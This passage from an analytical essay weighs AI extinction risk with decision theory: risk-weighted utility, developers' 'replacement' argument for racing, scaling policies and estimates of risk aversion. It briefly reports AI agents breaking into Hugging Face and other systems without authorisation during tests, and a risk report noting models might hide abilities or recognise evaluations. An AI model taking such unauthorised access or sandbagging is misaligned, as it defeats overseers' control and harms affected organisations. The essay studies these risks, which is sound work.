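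Pettigrew defends Buchak's theory with another two-stage example. Sheila, a birdwatcher, can visit a reserve with 49 new species or one that has 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. The probability that it has started is one half. The next day she has the same choice, except that the risky reserve has 100 species if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. If she is risk-averse and takes the choices one at a time, she picks the safe reserve twice and sees 98 species, although the two risky trips together would have guaranteed 100.

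Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices, she can plan ahead: she will see that taking the first risky trip would lead her to take the second, so she takes both. If she doesn't know about the second choice, she has merely been unlucky, and people who follow expected utility theory can also end up with a bad pair of bets when their evidence changes. This reply works for Sheila, but planning ahead doesn't help someone facing Allais's choices. They can foresee that they will take the gamble, but unless they can commit to A1, they can only avoid the information. The defence of the axiom therefore has some force, especially for a developer who will make a series of decisions and learn between them.

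*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) raises a different problem. If you value two options equally, you shouldn't mind tossing a coin to choose between them, but under Buchak's theory the toss can be worth less than either option. With squaring, a 91.3% chance of 1.2 is worth the same as a sure 1, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.956. The article also objects that neither expected utility theory nor Buchak's theory lets people's attitude to risk depend on the stakes. Many people who willingly gamble small sums would refuse to gamble with human survival, and neither theory treats that as a distinct attitude to risk.

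### Futures worse than extinction

Extra weight for the worst case works against AI if extinction is the worst case. Pettigrew considers what happens if something could be even worse. He compares doing nothing with two donations, one to a charity that tries to secure a long and happy future, and one to a charity that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Their effects on the probabilities are in units of one in ten billion:

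| Future | Value | Probability now | Happy-future charity | Peaceful-end charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | about 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The happy-future charity slightly raises the chance of misery, because some efforts to help humanity survive will succeed without making life good. Under expected utility theory it is still the best choice, since it adds three times as much probability to the best future as to the worst. When Pettigrew applies a risk function of p^1.5, a small change in the probability of the miserable future counts 1,000 times as much as the same change in the probability of the happy one, and the peaceful end becomes the best choice.

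This doesn't require an unusual aversion to risk. With the weighting p^1.5, Sheila would value an even chance of 100 species the same as a certainty of about 35. In Pettigrew's example, even someone who valued that chance the same as a certainty of 48 would favour extinction. The result depends heavily on his probabilities, which he calls very speculative. If the long happy future had a probability of one half instead of one in a million, the happy-future charity would again be the best choice, even with p^1.5.

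Pettigrew hopes that the argument goes wrong somewhere, but he finds no reply fully satisfying. One could accept the conclusion, or treat it as proof that Buchak's theory is mistaken. Another reply is that art, science and knowledge make good futures better by more than anything makes bad futures worse, but he finds this rather ad hoc. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

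*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* gives a more practical reply, that even a very risk-averse person might do better to reduce the later dangers directly than to prevent them by ending humanity. Pettigrew's own numbers support this. Suppose a third charity lowered the risk of a miserable future as much as the peaceful end would, but did so by making a mediocre future more likely by the same amount. It would be the better choice because it wouldn't sacrifice any good futures. The article also points out that our choices affect who will exist and how they will feel about risk, which makes it difficult to use their own attitudes to decide on their behalf.

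Buchak's theory also does not always rank extinction above survival. According to Pettigrew, Buchak has used it to argue that preventing extinction should take priority over improving people's health today, which should in turn take priority over raising the chance of a wonderful distant future.

In Pettigrew's miserable future, a small oligarchy might enslave everyone else. An AI developer who weights the worst cases heavily should therefore ask both whether a powerful system might kill everyone and who would control it. A project that slightly reduced the risk of extinction by putting a few people permanently in charge could be a bad choice under risk weighting, even if it looked good on average.

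## The developers' own argument for building

The cutoffs so far come from comparing a world with advanced AI to a world without it. The people who run AI companies mostly make a different comparison. They expect somebody to build advanced AI whatever they do, and they argue that the world is safer if careful companies take part. Someone who accepts this argument can work on building AI even if they believe it might kill everyone.

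### What the leaders have written

Amodei opened the September essay with the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully, succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now wants companies to slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up, but not to stop training models.

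Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger of building AI depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

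This is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats the probability of catastrophe as fixed. But a risk that depends on people's choices can be large if they choose badly, and each company controls only its own choices. Anyone deciding whether to allow a project still has to estimate how well its builders will behave.

Amodei wants to influence other companies through a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them. He also asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in that practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

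*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the September essay, which Hassabis called the "right path forward". Hassabis wants an industry body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk wants rivals to examine one another's models.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out their position in November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

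Neither company's essays give a probability of catastrophe, but Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10% or more elsewhere. Hubinger, the Anthropic safety lead quoted earlier, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. He also thinks Anthropic is doing its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making its goals match what people want). He has still stayed at the company. His estimate covers AI from every developer, so it doesn't show how much he thinks Anthropic raises or lowers the risk.

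Many of their employees share the worry about competition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people at frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They write that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signers he had talked to don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

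### The replacement argument in numbers

Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to build a powerful AI. If it stays out, there is a 90% chance that a rival builds one, and the rival's AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. Staying out therefore leaves a risk of 0.9 × 20% = 18%.

Suppose the company joins and the rival then certainly builds too. Each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. The company's system carries a 10% risk and the rival's carries 20%, so the total risk is half of 10% plus half of 20%, or 15%. Joining therefore lowers the risk by three percentage points, from 18%.

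But another competitor may speed up the whole field and leave everyone less time for safety work. If that adds five percentage points to the risk, joining brings it to 20%, and the company should have stayed out.

In symbols, let r be the probability that a rival builds if the company doesn't, q the risk from the rival's system and m the risk from the company's own. Let w be the company's chance of finishing first and a the risk added by acceleration. Joining lowers the total risk if

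r × q > w × m + (1 − w) × q + a

which rearranges to

w × (q − m) > (1 − r) × q + a

The left side is the company's safety advantage multiplied by its chance of finishing first. The right side is the harm from joining, which is the lost chance that nobody would have built the AI plus the acceleration. In the example, an advantage worth five points outweighs a harm of two points but not one of seven.

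| Assumption changed | Risk if the company stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 15% |
| Joining speeds up the field and adds 5 points | 18% | 20% |
| The rival is only 70% likely to build alone | 14% | 15% |
| The company's own system carries a 16% risk | 18% | 18% |
| The company finishes first only one time in five | 18% | 18% |
| The company's example cuts the rival's risk to 16% | 18% | 13% |
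| Either system could cause a catastrophe | 18% | 28% |

The sixth row represents the Race to the Top, which strengthens the company's case considerably. The last row weakens it most, because it assumes that the second system to arrive is as dangerous as the first and that the two risks are statistically independent. Under those assumptions, another developer adds danger however careful it is. Amodei would reply that well-built AI is among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. In this example, the company's AI would have to cut the rival's risk from 20% to below 9% for joining to make the world safer.

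### Who would replace whom

If one company declines to build, the probability that another will build instead is usually high. If five rivals would each build with a probability of one half, and they decided independently, at least one of them would build 97% of the time. Ignoring the chance that nobody builds would then make little difference to the company's decision, which depends on whether its safety advantage outweighs the harm from accelerating development.

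If a government stopped every company in its territory, only foreign developers could take their place, so the chance that someone else builds the system would be lower than if a single company stopped. If that chance were 40%, stopping would leave a risk of 8%, compared with 15% from going ahead. The same argument can therefore justify a company in building AI and its government in stopping every company from doing so.

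The probability also depends on how many developers accept the argument. If each company builds because it expects the others to, they will all be right, even if each would have stopped had it trusted the others to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race.

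China is the main reason Amodei gives for not relying on an American slowdown. According to The Indian Express, he argues that US companies shouldn't slow down alone while Chinese companies are free to advance. He wants the United States to spend the next three to five years widening its lead, partly through export controls on chips, and thinks this would leave more room to negotiate limits later.

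The danger of an authoritarian rival can change the result. Suppose a safe AI in such a rival's hands would be a tenth as bad as extinction. Staying out leaves an 18% risk of catastrophe and a 72% chance that the rival succeeds, which together are as bad as a 25% risk of extinction. Joining, even with five points of acceleration, is as bad as about a 24% risk of extinction. A company that accepts these numbers should join, but only if the rival that would replace it is authoritarian. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, the companies best placed to take over its customers and researchers would be American ones such as OpenAI and Google.

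Even if the replacement argument is correct, building AI may still be bad for the world. A planner with γ = 2 accepts an extinction risk of at most 14.3%, so that planner would refuse a 15% risk for any amount of wealth. The company could still be right to join, because it can't prevent AI from being built and can only choose between a 15% and an 18% risk. If all the developers could agree to stop and check that the others had stopped, they would no longer have this reason to build.

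In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. If Amodei would still oppose it, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his belief that people can build it safely. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it or explaining how Anthropic would find out if the belief were wrong.

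### Measuring risk against what rivals do

Anthropic has written a version of this reasoning into its safety policy. The original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

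Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is worded more carefully. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore allows for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

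Under the policy, if the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly on the argument that its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its capabilities and protections compare with its competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and how it has tried to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

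Anthropic firmly commits to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up with them. If a close competitor is careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Its commitments are therefore weakest in the kind of race its leaders say they are in.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

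Marginal reasoning makes sense for some kinds of misuse. A terrorist who can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model gains little from a second model that gives the same instructions. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because rivals' agents don't make a company's own agents any safer. If five companies each run AI agents with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 4.9%, and it falls by almost a full percentage point if any one of them stops. A policy that measures risk against rivals should treat misuse and loss of control separately.

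The change also reduces trust. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic with being open about the change, but argues that abandoning earlier promises makes it harder for companies and governments to coordinate. If that is right, the change raises the replacement probability that Anthropic uses to justify it.

### The critics

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon thinks that many people at OpenAI haven't grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff have but race because they believe somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and argued that a company should be far more certain that there is no safer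 path before racing.

Coxon objects mainly to the replacement probability. Anthropic treats its rivals' plans as more or less given, while Coxon thinks recent incidents have made agreements between American companies more realistic and a temporary ban on improving capabilities may be necessary to prevent a global race. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), and Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). They seem to agree about the danger but differ over what one company can do about it.

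Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, doubts that any company keeps much of a safety advantage in a race. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes them all to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic hasn't had an incident as serious as the one at OpenAI, whose agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, but Benton thinks that is partly luck. Anthropic has found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations.

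The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies, as Coxon and Benton did. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that he once engaged in motivated reasoning himself, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He makes a similar criticism of the companies in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, complaining that they admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions, and then plead that they are locked in a race.

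Motivated reasoning is a serious problem for the replacement argument, because all its numbers are guesses and small changes in them can reverse the answer. Every company would like to think it is the most careful, though at most one can be. In the basic example, a company that believes its own system carries a 10% risk should join, but joining makes things worse if the true risk is above 16%.

Bengio's advice also has a replacement problem. If the most careful researchers leave and others fill their posts, the company may become more dangerous without slowing down. Leaving would help if enough people left to slow the company, or if they did more good elsewhere. Benton is moving to METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI. A public resignation may also do more than a quiet one. Amodei's first essay appeared four days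 after Coxon resigned, although he gives other reasons for writing it.

Anthropic's evidence that its own models are safe also has gaps, some of which the company acknowledges. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, partly because they probably aren't hiding strong abilities, and partly because severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considers it only somewhat likely that its protections would prevent a catastrophe. The company also concedes that its models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that they might change suddenly as they get larger.

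These doubts are awkward for a company whose case depends on being safer than its rivals. To the extent that Anthropic relies on its models' limited abilities for safety, it has no advantage over competitors whose models have similar limits, and this protection weakens as its models become more capable. Anthropic might still be safer than its competitors, but its report on itself isn't enough to show that.

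Outsiders know even less about acceleration. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by six weeks and will wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and complains that it couldn't tell whether other companies were working to comparable standards. Such delays should reduce the acceleration if they are real and rivals don't use them to catch up. But techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators employee-like access could let outsiders verify future delays. That access couldn't show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, which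 the replacement argument also depends on.

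## How risk averse people are, and how this is measured

Log utility and γ = 2 can imply very different decisions about AI, so it helps to know which is closer to people's preferences. Economists can't observe a utility function directly, so they estimate its curvature from choices about work, saving, gambles and health. The estimates depend heavily on which choices they study.

### Work, saving and income

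Working hours provide one estimate of γ. A higher wage makes an extra hour of work pay more, but it also makes people richer, so they need the extra money less. For someone who lives entirely on wages, these effects cancel out if γ = 1, and hours stay the same. If γ is above 1, people work less as wages rise. Suppose a 1% rise in pay would make people work 0.5% longer if it didn't also reduce their need for money. Doubling their wages would then cut their hours by 16% at γ = 2 and by 41% at γ = 10. In 2006 the economist Raj Chetty applied this kind of reasoning to existing studies of working hours. He estimated a γ of around 1, and found values above 2 hard to reconcile with the studies because people don't cut their hours that sharply when wages rise.

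Estimates of γ based on saving can be much higher. In the CRRA family, γ also determines how readily people postpone consumption when interest rates are high, and a high γ means they hardly respond. In 1988 Robert Hall found that American consumption barely responded to interest rates, which corresponds to a γ of 10 or more. Growiec and Prettner cite both Hall and Chetty for their range of 0.7 to 2, which they say comfortably includes the reasonable estimates. The range fits Chetty's result but is far below Hall's. Hall measured attitudes to time rather than risk, but Growiec and Prettner's model uses the same γ for both.

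Other researchers ask people about gambles. In the 1990s, Robert Barsky and colleagues asked thousands of older Americans whether they would leave a secure job for one that was equally likely to double their income for life or cut it by a third. Someone with γ = 2 would be indifferent. Nearly two thirds refused even when the possible cut was a fifth, which implies a γ above 3.76. About one in eight would have risked losing half their income, which implies a γ below 1. Using Jones's value of life, the largest extinction risk worth taking for unlimited wealth is 14% at γ = 2, 6% at 3.76 and 2% at 10.

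Answers about gambles may exaggerate the curvature of utility, though. Suppose someone with $50,000 turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, as many people would. CRRA utility can explain this only if γ is above 45. But with γ that high, the person would also turn down an even chance of winning unlimited wealth or losing $800, which is absurd. Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this result in 2000. Most caution about small bets must therefore have another cause, such as a special dislike of losses, and the same dislike probably influenced the answers about jobs.

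In these models, γ can also determine how much a planner cares about inequality. At γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income, and 2,500 times as much to someone with a fiftieth of it. A person could easily reject the figure of 2,500 and still be very cautious about gambles. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows how people's preferences about the timing of consumption relate to their caution about existential risk, calling this "uncharted territory".

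### Pay for dangerous jobs

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come largely from wages. Researchers compare the pay of workers in jobs with different death rates, after allowing for education, experience and other differences. The usual estimate of $10 million corresponds to $1,000 more a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death. Dangerous jobs attract people who worry less about danger, so this pay premium may be too small for everyone else. These jobs are also often dirty or exhausting, and part of the premium may pay for that, which would make the estimate too high.

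Jones values a life at $10 million in both AI papers but uses different figures for annual consumption. The first paper uses $40,000, which makes a year of life worth about six years' consumption. The second uses $56,000, the American average in 2023, which lowers the ratio to about four and a half. With γ = 2, this change alone raises the cutoff for unlimited wealth from 14% to 18%. In the second paper's simulations, Jones also varies the value of life from half to one and a half times the central figure.

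A bigger problem is that small risks reveal almost nothing about curvature. The following table starts from Jones's original value of life and shows how rich people would have to become, permanently, to accept a single risk of death:

| Risk of death | Consumption needed with log utility | Consumption needed with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% more | 0.06% more |
| 1 in 100 | 6.2% more | 6.5% more |
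| 1 in 10 | 1.95 times today's | 3 times today's |
| 3 in 10 | 13 times today's | no amount is enough |

Wage studies cover risks like those in the first row, so they can't distinguish between the two columns, however accurate they are. But decisions about AI may involve risks like those in the last two rows.

Differences between rich and poor workers are more informative, because the more sharply utility curves, the more people should pay for safety as they get richer. Doubling someone's consumption multiplies the value of their life by 4.3 if γ = 2, and by 2.2 with log utility (γ = 1). The US Department of Transportation raises its figure for the value of life roughly in proportion to income, and a 2003 review by Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found that doubling income raised the value of life by only about half. This evidence favours a γ of 1 or less, and therefore more tolerance of risk,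 while the job gambles favour much higher values.

Even a perfect estimate of how people value their own lives might not apply to extinction, because extinction leaves nobody to have children. Growiec and Prettner cite work suggesting that evolution should have made people more averse to risks that affect everyone at once than to equally large risks that affect people separately. If so, a society could reasonably let people take dangerous jobs and still refuse the same level of risk from AI.

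### Trading years of life

Bostrom's main estimate of γ for years of life, 0.26, matches a result in Bleichrodt and Pinto's *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility*. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by how healthy it is.) Bleichrodt and Pinto interviewed 51 economics students in Barcelona, who each imagined having one of two equally likely diseases and choosing a treatment before knowing which. One treatment gave 55 years of life if they had the first disease and none if they had the second. The other gave 45 years or some shorter period, depending on the disease. The students said how long the shorter period would have to be for the two treatments to seem equally good.

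The typical answer was 2.3 years, so 2.3 years with the second disease made up for losing ten with the first. The interviewers then added the 2.3 years to the first treatment and asked again. The typical answer rose to 5.1 years, and reached 22.6 after six rounds. Each increase made up for the same loss of ten years, so all six increases had equal utility. The first increase was 2.3 years and the last was 5.3, so later years added less utility.

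About 59% of the students had concave utility for years of life and 27% had roughly linear utility. When Bleichrodt and Pinto fitted a power curve to each student's answers, the average power was 0.74, which gives γ = 0.26. Their method still works if people give probabilities the wrong weight. An earlier study of testicular cancer patients found that the median patient was indifferent between four certain years and an even chance of ten years or immediate death. That answer fits a power of about 0.76, but it also fits linear utility if patients treat a 50% chance as if it were 40%.

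Bostrom also considers values of γ from 0.15 to 0.35. The top of that range matches a result in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 1,300 members of the Spanish public. One group said how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with various health problems. The researchers used those answers to predict how a second group would compare mixtures of good and bad health, and a power of 0.65 (γ = 0.35) predicted best. Estimates also depend on how the questions are worded. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* reports a power of 0.415 overall, but 0.654 when the questions gave lifespans in years and 0.403 when they gave them in days.

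All these powers support high cutoffs for very long lives. However, an exponential curve, which has a ceiling, fitted the Barcelona students' answers about as well as the power curve did. It gives a completely different result when used in the earlier simplified comparison with 40 certain years of life:

| Curve | Cutoff for 80 years | Cutoff for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.74 (Barcelona students) | 40% | 93% |
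| Power of 0.65 (Spanish public) | 36% | 90% |
| Power of 0.415 (later study) | 25% | 77% |
| Exponential (Barcelona students) | 14% | 16% |

If lifespans vary as they do in Bostrom's model, the exponential cutoff for 1,400 years rises to 34%, still far below 93%. The bounded curve Bostrom tested was also exponential, but he chose its curvature to match γ = 0.26 at the size of the prize from a successful launch. The curve fitted to the students bends about eleven times as fast. Bostrom's separate discounting of future years explains only part of this difference.

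The Spanish survey found that a power curve predicted people's answers clearly better than an exponential one, which somewhat supports Bostrom's choice. But its questions covered about ten years of life, and the students' answers typically stopped at about 23, so neither study can establish the shape of the curve at very long lifespans.

### One pill in a billion

In fitting their curves, Bleichrodt and Pinto excluded any that would make a person refuse every risk of death, because people do accept such risks. Some people, however, say they would refuse even a very small one. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) reanalyses an experiment that Olivier Chanel ran in 1998 and again in 2009. Participants imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow a pill from a billion identical ones, one of which was deadly. In 1998, about half refused.

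The risk is one in a billion, which a healthy 20-year-old faces every 45 seconds at the death rate used in Bostrom's model. If people valued money linearly, refusing to take this risk for $220,000 would mean that they valued their lives at more than $220 trillion. At the usual value of $10 million per life, $220,000 should be enough to compensate for a risk of about 1 in 45, which is 22 million times larger.

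Blasco and Chichilnisky show that a sufficiently concave utility function could explain refusing this particular offer. But some participants said they would refuse however many harmless pills were added to the pile, and no ordinary utility function can explain that. Let p be the chance of picking the deadly pill. The expected utility of swallowing one is

p × u(death) + (1 − p) × u(life with $220,000 more)

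As the probability of death, p, shrinks towards zero, the expected utility of the gamble approaches the utility of life with the extra money, which is better than life without it. The person should therefore accept when p is small enough, unless death has a utility of minus infinity, which would rule out everyday risks too.

Blasco and Chichilnisky favour a rule that adds a term for catastrophe. It gives weight λ (unrelated to Weitzman's λ) to expected value and the remaining weight to the worst outcome, however unlikely. In their example, which values a life at $3 million, someone whose λ is below about 0.93 refuses the pill at any odds. But the example treats refusing as perfectly safe. Anyone might die today without taking the pill, so the worst outcome is possible either way. If the catastrophe term applies to both choices, it cancels, and the person should take the pill after all.

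The refusals have simpler explanations. The $220,000 offer was hypothetical, and people may have distrusted it, found a billion hard to picture, or objected to putting a price on their life. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for any new theory of choice. It is better evidence that many people won't name an acceptable risk of death when asked directly, even if they accept larger risks every day.

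### Surveys about AI

Recent surveys ask people about danger from AI without asking how much of it they would accept. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Most respondents opposed developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. This demand for proof suggests they would tolerate almost no risk, but three quarters of respondents wanted strong regulation, preferably like that of medicines. Regulators approve medicines that occasionally kill patients, so many of these people might accept some danger if an independent body had checked it.

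Other surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. They may think nothing can be done about it, or they may not really believe their answer, so their voting priorities don't show that they find the risk acceptable.

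In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI development continued unimpeded, how confident people were, and how high a global priority the problem should be. Only 89 people could be matched across the two surveys, and people who chose to attend such a talk are unlikely to represent the public.

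None of these three surveys can settle what risk is acceptable. A better survey would describe the benefits, the risk and the alternative. For example, it could ask: "Suppose AI would cure most diseases and double everyone's income. What is the highest chance of human extinction you would accept, if the only other choice was never to build it?" It could then ask the same people what they would accept if ten more years of research would halve the risk. Researchers should also offer one group a risk of 1 in 10 and another a risk of 1 in a million. If both groups gave the same answer, as the people who refused the pill at any odds presumably would, researchers should not treat that answer as a measured cutoff.

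### The people who decide

Public attitudes to risk may have little influence on the decision to develop frontier AI. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make it, and think these people's public appearances and careers suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". They suggest representing such a decision with a risk aversion coefficient (γ) of 1 or less, which is lower than the value they prefer for society.

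Growiec and Prettner infer this attitude rather than measure it, but studies of other business leaders are consistent with it. In 2013 John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri reported that American chief executives scored significantly higher than the general public on psychological tests of optimism and risk tolerance. Founders take especially large financial risks. Robert Hall and Susan Woodward found in 2010 that nearly three quarters of founders backed by venture capital received nothing when their investors exited. The average payoff was $5.8 million, yet someone with γ = 2 and less than about $700,000 in savings would still have been better off in an ordinary job.

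People may start companies anyway because they have a low γ, have enough money already, enjoy the work or overestimate their chances. Only the first is a risk preference in the economist's sense. Being willing to gamble with money also doesn't prove that someone would gamble with lives. A founder can go bankrupt and start again, and γ for consumption doesn't measure how much the founder values other people's survival.

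For AI companies, overconfidence and risk tolerance call for different safeguards. An independent estimate of the danger could correct a chief executive who wrongly thinks the risk is 1%, but it would not restrain one who knows the risk is 10% and is willing to take it on everyone's behalf.

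## When risks and benefits are not independent

Even an honest estimate of the danger can mislead people who combine it carelessly with other estimates. If two events are statistically independent, the probability of both is the product of their individual probabilities. This assumption is convenient, and most calculations about AI risk rely on it somewhere. (It is different from the independence axiom, which concerns preferences.) It can make AI look either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on which quantities are linked.

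### Benefit and danger

AI might raise living standards by more than electricity did, and it might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Jones points out that these possibilities are correlated, because the AI most likely to transform the economy is also the most likely to threaten humanity. Jones's models treat the growth rate and the hazard as known, so they don't have to account for this correlation. But anyone who averages forecasts of the benefit and the risk separately, then multiplies the averages, is assuming that the two are independent.

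Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. Strong AI is worth 10 if it goes well but carries a 10% risk of ruin, which is worth 0. Weak AI is worth 1 and carries no risk. The average value if AI goes well is 5.5 and the average risk is 5%, so multiplying the averages gives 5.5 × 0.95 = 5.225. The true expected value is half of 10 × 0.9 plus half of 1, which is 5.0. Multiplying the averages overstates AI's value because it assigns half of the risk to weak AI, where only 1 is at stake.

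With two equally likely cases, the size of the error is a quarter of the difference in value times the difference in risk. Here that is 9 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.225, which probably wouldn't change anyone's decision, but a larger risk could. The log planner from the earlier examples gives today's world a score of 6. Suppose weak AI would safely double consumption (6.69), while strong AI would raise it 55-fold (10.01) at a 50% risk of extinction. Multiplying the average score by the average chance of survival gives 6.26, so the planner goes ahead, but the true expected value is 5.85, so the planner should refuse.

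With γ = 2 the error is only 0.06, because a 55-fold rise is hardly better than a doubling, and the planner refuses either way. The error is also tiny for small steps, so averages work well enough when Jones compares one year's growth with one year's hazard to test whether to switch the AI on for a first year.

Larger benefits can also come with smaller risks. An AI that reliably does what people want would be both safer and more useful than one that doesn't. If the AI worth 10 were safe and the AI worth 1 carried the 10% risk, the true value would be 5.45, and multiplying the averages would make AI look worse than it is. The direction of the error depends on what people are unsure about. Uncertainty about how capable AI will become tends to link large gains with large risks, while uncertainty about how well developers can control it tends to link large gains with small risks.

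### Everyone at once, or one at a time

A 10% chance that everyone dies and an independent 10% risk of death for each person have the same expected death toll, 800 million out of eight billion. If the risks were independent, the toll would almost certainly be within about 100,000 of that number, and the chance of extinction would be 0.1 to the power of eight billion, which is effectively zero. If everyone shares a single risk, there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that nobody dies.

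Jones's planner sees no difference between these cases, but someone with catastrophe aversion might, because they prefer a predictable number of deaths to a gamble with the same average. Risk equity is a different concern, a preference for giving people equal chances of dying. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that the two aims conflict.

The conflict is easiest to see with two people and an average of one death:

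| How the risk works | Each person's risk | Both die | Exactly one dies | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person is certain to die | 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each person has a separate coin flip | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin decides which of them dies | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
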